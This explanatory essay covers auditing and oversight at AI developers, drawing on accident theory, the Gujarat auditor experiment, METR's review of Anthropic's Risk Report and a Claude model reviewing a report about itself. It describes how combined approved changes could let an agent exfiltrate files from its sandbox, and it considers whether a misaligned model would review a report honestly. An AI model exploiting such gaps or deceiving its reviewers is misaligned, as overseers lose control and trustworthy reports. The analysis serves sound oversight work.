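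He also saw a conflict over who should be in charge. People facing a strange combination of faults need the freedom to improvise, but tight coupling requires everyone to follow orders exactly. Researchers on high-reliability organisations answer that aircraft carrier crews manage both, following strict procedures in normal operations but letting the person nearest the danger take over in an emergency.

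The political scientist Scott Sagan tested the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) by studying the American nuclear arsenal. It looked like an easy case for the optimists because it had never had an accidental detonation and its safety budget was enormous. If he found serious near misses there, the record might be due more to luck than to good organisation.

Sagan found many near misses. One night during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence and set off a sabotage alarm. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring triggered the alarm for launching nuclear-armed fighters instead. The pilots believed that war had begun and were about to take off when an officer drove onto the runway to stop them. The figure on the fence was probably a bear, and the danger came from the safety system itself. Sagan also found that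 units sometimes hid their mistakes or blamed individuals, so the organisation learned less from its near misses than it could have.

Sagan concluded that the evidence fitted Perrow's theory better. His critics could reply that none of the near misses ended in a detonation, which is what one would expect if the defences worked. The dispute is hard to settle because both theories are hard to refute. Perrow doesn't say how often accidents should happen, so a long safe period doesn't disprove his theory. And if a supposedly reliable organisation has a disaster, its admirers can say that it had already stopped being reliable.

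The theories also apply to different kinds of failure. Perrow didn't count Challenger as a normal accident, because a single part failed after years of warnings and managers launched anyway. Better discipline could have prevented that, but it does much less against combinations of faults that nobody has foreseen.

### Do these lessons apply to AI developers?

In OpenAI's Hugging Face incident, the package server was a safety measure that gave agents a new path, which is the sort of interaction Perrow described. The decision in June to let the test continue is closer to Vaughan's account.

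AI companies can reduce tight coupling. For example, OpenAI's Control Room can stop a job quickly, which gives people time to intervene. Companies have less control over complexity because they can't fully predict what a new model will do with the tools around it.

The greatest difference between AI companies and the Navy is the speed of change. Seawater puts the same pressure on a hull as it did in 1963, and a submarine serves for about 30 years, so a test that worked on the last submarine will probably work on the next. AI models change much faster, and a sandbox that contained last year's model may not contain this year's. A standard can therefore slip at an AI company even if everyone follows it, because the models get better at escaping. A yearly review of the rules suits a shipyard but could miss several generations of models. It makes more sense for a sandbox's approval to lapse when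 a more capable model arrives, so that the new model triggers the review.

AI companies also get little feedback. A carrier crew repeats the same task so often that it soon finds out if its methods are getting worse. A company that had released 20 models without a catastrophe could rule out only risks above about 14 percent per release, which is nearly useless. Near misses are more frequent, but somebody has to look for them, as Anthropic's searches of its evaluation records showed.

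Methods that don't depend on long experience seem most likely to transfer. A company can require a test result for each safety claim from its first day, stop the manager of a late project from granting her own exceptions, and compare each departure with the original rule. Learning by repetition, which the carriers rely on, transfers much less well to work that changes every few months.

No published study has tested any of this at an AI developer. A company could start by measuring how far each exception it granted in the past year departs from the rule as first written, then plotting the results by date. If later exceptions are consistently further from the rule, the company's standards are slipping, even if every approval looked reasonable at the time.

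## Audits and outside review

Staff who review their own team's exceptions may find them as reasonable as when they granted them. In an audit, someone who took no part in the decisions reviews a sample of them and checks whether people treated similar cases alike and followed the written process. The auditor also checks whether the safeguards listed in the company's records are running.

### Reading, re-judging and testing

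No single method covers all of this:

| Method | What the auditor does | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Document review | Compares the records of past decisions with the rules | Decisions nobody recorded, and false entries |
| Re-judgement | Has new reviewers decide old cases without seeing the original answers | Facts that never reached the file, and mistakes that old and new reviewers share |
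| Live testing | Tries to get past a safeguard, or plants something it should catch | Routes the tester didn't try, and unequal decisions about who gets the safeguard |

The source of the sample affects what a document review can find. Suppose an auditor is checking access to model weights. If she samples only from the approval forms, every grant she sees will have a form. She should also sample from the server's log of who opened the files and look for the matching forms, which can reveal access nobody approved. Checking sampled forms against the log shows whether access ended on the agreed date.

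A reviewer has to know what is missing from the records. The Office of Rep. Casar asked which period, models and types of evaluation Anthropic's first search for incidents had covered. This was a good question, because the search had missed a set of transcripts.

An auditor can check whether similar requests got the same answer by matching them on the features that ought to matter, such as the model, the purpose and who vetted the requester. Suppose 9 of 30 matched pairs got different answers. She then looks in those nine pairs for a difference that would explain the answers, such as an open connection in only one of the two sandboxes. If she finds none, either the decisions were inconsistent or the form had no place to record the fact that explained them.

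Re-judgement resembles a noise audit, except that the original reviewer made a real decision, with a queue of cases and perhaps an impatient colleague waiting. The baseline for how often the new reviewers disagree with the original decisions is how often they disagree with each other. If both rates are 20 percent, the original reviewer was no noisier than anyone else. If they disagree with the original decisions in 35 percent of cases and with each other in 20 percent, something else affected the original decisions, such as a deadline or facts that nobody wrote down. The new reviewers must not know how each case turned out, or they will judge it with hindsight.

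Neither method shows whether a safeguard works. That takes a live test.

### Why one test is not enough

A live test shows only that a safeguard worked on the day of the test. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI wrote that establishing security guarantees once is not enough, because production environments change rapidly. It attributed accidental gaps to human error, to several apparently unrelated changes that combine over days or weeks, and to engineers not realising that a change affects security.

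Faults created by several changes together are the hardest for an audit of documents to catch. Suppose one engineer lets test sandboxes save files to a shared folder. A week later, another sets up a machine that copies files from that folder. Then a third connects that machine to the internet so that it can publish software. Each change has a valid approval, but together they let an agent send files out of its sandbox. An auditor who reads the three approvals may find nothing wrong. A tester could find the fault without knowing about the changes, by saving a marked file in the sandbox and checking whether it appears on the internet.

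If a change breaks a safeguard at a random time, a yearly test will find the fault after six months on average, and a weekly test after three and a half days. People can't test everything weekly, so OpenAI wants AI agents to continually try to break the guarantees its environments depend on. In August it described this as work in progress. Existing security teams were making the first assessments, and the tests were to cover individual systems, settings and supporting services, such as the package server in the July incident.

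OpenAI plans to use its own models as automated testers, but a different attacker may find kinds of weakness that they overlook. A test in which an agent tries to break out of a sandbox needs the same written scope and live monitor as any other hazardous test.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

An auditor with good methods may still have reasons not to use them. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment that tested this with the pollution regulator of Gujarat, an industrial state in India.

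Since 1996, heavily polluting plants there had needed a yearly audit from a certified firm. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could withdraw a firm's certificate for false reports. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, but the researchers estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000. At the lower price, some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

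The study covered 473 plants. The researchers randomly moved about half of them to a new system, which differed from the old one in four ways:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeats. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

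Late in the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at plants still under the old system. Auditors had reported that 7 percent of these plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in chimney smoke, but 59 percent exceeded it in the repeat readings. Of the auditors' readings, 73 percent were just under the limit (between 75 and 100 percent of it), compared with 19 percent of the repeat readings.

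The auditors' reports agreed with one another very closely because many auditors were making up figures that would attract no attention. Anyone who compared only the reports would have seen very little noise. The bias became visible when someone else repeated the measurements.

Across all pollutants, about 29 percent of readings under the old system falsely showed that a plant was within the limit. The new system cut that share by about 80 percent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so better auditors can't explain the improvement. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system. The worst polluters seem to have made most of the reductions, probably because the regulator saves its harshest penalties for them. The share of readings within the limit hardly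 changed.

The size of that reduction is uncertain because it depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants under the old system. When the researchers capped the highest 1 percent of readings, the difference fell to 0.11. The new system also did not end false reporting. Its auditors still reported 39 percent of their particle readings as just under the limit, while only 14 percent of the repeat readings fell in that range.

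The experiment tested the four changes as a package. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the pay had its own effect, but the researchers didn't randomise it. They argue that the changes depend on each other. For example, repeat checks do less good if plants can still choose their auditors, because an auditor who wants to be hired again gains from a reputation for leniency.

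An AI company could copy the repeat checks, but it would need a regulator or a shared fund to assign its auditor independently. Paying auditors for accuracy is also harder to arrange, because no instrument can measure a model's true risk. It could work for plain facts, such as whether a sandbox was sealed, or for the share of planted faults that an auditor finds.

### METR's review of the February Risk Report

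Outside reviewers of AI developers still depend heavily on the company they review. In February, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argued that its models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examined that argument between March and April. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but removed nothing from the review. METR wants future agreements to let the developer redact a review but not veto it.

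METR saw more than the public did. Anthropic gave it an internal review of the report, some results from its monitoring for signs that AI was speeding up research, and the questions from a staff survey. METR also had material from an earlier review, including answers to more than two dozen questions. But it received only summaries of Anthropic's follow-up conversations with survey participants.

Those conversations mattered because Anthropic relied mainly on the survey, which collected the opinions of 16 staff. Its models did so well on most of its tests of autonomous work that the tests no longer gave useful information. The crucial question was whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The most sceptical answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 percent. If all 16 people had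 put the chance at 40 percent, the survey would still have shown no concern. METR suggested adding an option for a chance below 1 percent, or letting people write in any figure.

Five of the 16 participants at first chose a different answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then wrote that no participant thought the model met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly answered the question, and METR (2026) objected that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no. METR expected Anthropic to correct this in the published report.

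Asking only those five people to reconsider treats like cases differently. Suppose a company surveys 100 people, of whom 30 believe a model has crossed a threshold, and one in ten people in each group ticks the wrong box. Then 34 people say yes, 7 of them by mistake. If the company follows up with only those 34, it corrects the 7 mistakes and reports 27, but never finds the 3 people who said no by mistake. The result is too low even if nobody pressures the people it contacts. METR, which saw no reason to think Anthropic had applied strong pressure, counted the follow-ups as a minor issue.

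METR was more worried about whether staff can judge such things at all. In its own 2025 trial, experienced programmers believed AI tools had made them about 20 percent faster, but the tools had made them 19 percent slower. METR also thought Anthropic's question was too narrow, because AI could speed up research dangerously by doing all the experiments while people still chose the direction.

METR nonetheless agreed that the risk was very low. It based this largely on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on months of public use without credible reports that the model had automated a dangerous field. If it had seen only Anthropic's original report, it would probably have disagreed. Anthropic's answer was therefore probably correct, but its method was weak. Using the same survey, Anthropic might have judged a more dangerous model safe if most staff had put the chance just below 50 percent.

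The review tested one argument about one group of models. It did not cover whether Anthropic had judged earlier models by the same standard, so it was not an audit of consistency. It also relied on Anthropic's honesty. In an earlier pilot of this kind of review, METR (2025) saw internal documents, received written answers and interviewed staff, but still had to take many claims in good faith. METR warned that its methods would not withstand a developer who tried to game them. Anthropic (2025) published the pilot report with reviews by METR and an internal team, and largely agreed with both.

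Outside review is still not routine. According to thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic says in its policy only that it will "work towards a practice of" getting comprehensive public reviews of its Risk Reports. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an outside review, but The Next Web reports that the Trust did not request one for the August report.

People with no special access can also check whether a company has followed a rule, if the rule is specific enough. Anthropic's policy says that when it publicly deploys a model significantly more capable than those in its latest Risk Report, it will publish a discussion of how the new model affects the report's analysis. A forum post, *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos*, accuses the company of missing this step. Readers can look for the discussion themselves, though they may disagree about what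 counts as one.

### A report reviewed by its own subject

Anthropic also had one of its models review part of the August report before publication. According to The Next Web, an instance of Claude Mythos 5 received access to internal Slack channels, documents and code. It spent 24 minutes looking for anything the draft misrepresented, left out or redacted without good reason.

The model's review first notes that a Claude model is assessing Anthropic's assessment of Claude models. It calls the draft candid and largely faithful, but makes three criticisms. The first is that one passage was "more reassuring than the full record supports". The second is that the draft relied on the training-data filters that had repeatedly failed, and that some evaluations had leaked into the training data. The third is that Anthropic completely redacted an incident the model considered among the most informative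 about alignment, although it could have published a less detailed version. The review also discloses that senior staff had disagreed about whether to raise the risk rating.

Anthropic called the criticisms fair and published them. It said the first two would have been worth addressing in more detail if there had been more time.

Mythos 5's review involved a conflict of interest beyond that of a company reviewing its own work. Anthropic trained the model, wrote its instructions and decided what to do with its answer. The report was also about whether models like Mythos 5 might deceive people. A human employee reviewing it would have a conflict too, but usually wouldn't be the source of the danger. If Mythos 5 were misaligned in the way the report is meant to rule out, its review would be worth very little.

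The criticisms are some evidence that the model wasn't simply praising its developer, but they don't show what it missed. Anthropic could test for omissions by removing an important incident from a copy of the draft and seeing whether the model notices. It could also repeat the review several times and compare the results, or give the same files to a model from another developer, which would have a different conflict of interest. The model's broad access is the most useful part of the exercise, because it searched in minutes what a person could spend weeks reading, and an outside reviewer could then check the passages it found.

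### What the rules require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how the company uses outside parties to assess catastrophic risks and how well its safeguards work. A company may not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. The law doesn't require an independent audit. SB 1047, an earlier California bill, would have required one every year, but the governor vetoed it in 2024.

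The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI deals more directly with whether companies follow their frameworks. Signing is voluntary, but it gives companies a way to show that they meet their duties under the EU AI Act. Under the code's safety and security chapter, a company reviews its framework at least once a year, including any cases in which it didn't follow the framework and why. The chapter also calls for independent evaluators to test the riskiest models, with some exceptions. These evaluators examine what a model can do, not how the company makes decisions.

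In September 2026, six American technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a White House accord. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, so it can't prevent a company from choosing and paying its own auditor, as the plants in Gujarat did.

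An "audit" required by a rule can mean very different things, depending on who appoints the auditor, whether the auditor sees individual decisions or only policies, whether the auditor may test safeguards, and who reads the findings. The same points are worth checking in other state measures, such as SB 315 in Illinois.

### Following the framework and still deciding differently

A company can comply fully with its framework and still treat similar cases differently. Suppose a framework requires two people to approve any access to model weights and write down a reason. In March, two approvers grant a researcher's request for two days' access. In April, two other approvers refuse an identical request from a researcher on another team. Both decisions followed the process, because the framework specifies who decides and how, but not which requests to approve.

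More detailed frameworks narrow the gap but do not close it, because words such as "sufficient" still leave room for judgement. Published frameworks also focus on catastrophic risks, so they do not cover many everyday decisions about alerts, sandboxes and contractors' accounts.

The opposite can happen as well. A team that skips the second approver for everyone breaks the rule, but treats all its requesters alike.

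An auditor may need to report both how often decisions follow the required process and how often similar requests get different answers without a recorded reason. Suppose she checks 50 access decisions and finds that all of them have two approvers and a written reason, so compliance is 100 percent. She then compares 20 pairs of similar requests and finds 6 pairs with different answers and no recorded difference to explain them. A regulator who asks whether the company follows its framework would be satisfied with the first figure, but an engineer could use the second to see how much the answer to her request depends on who reads it. The company has to record refusals as well as approvals so that the auditor can match granted requests with similar ones that were refused.
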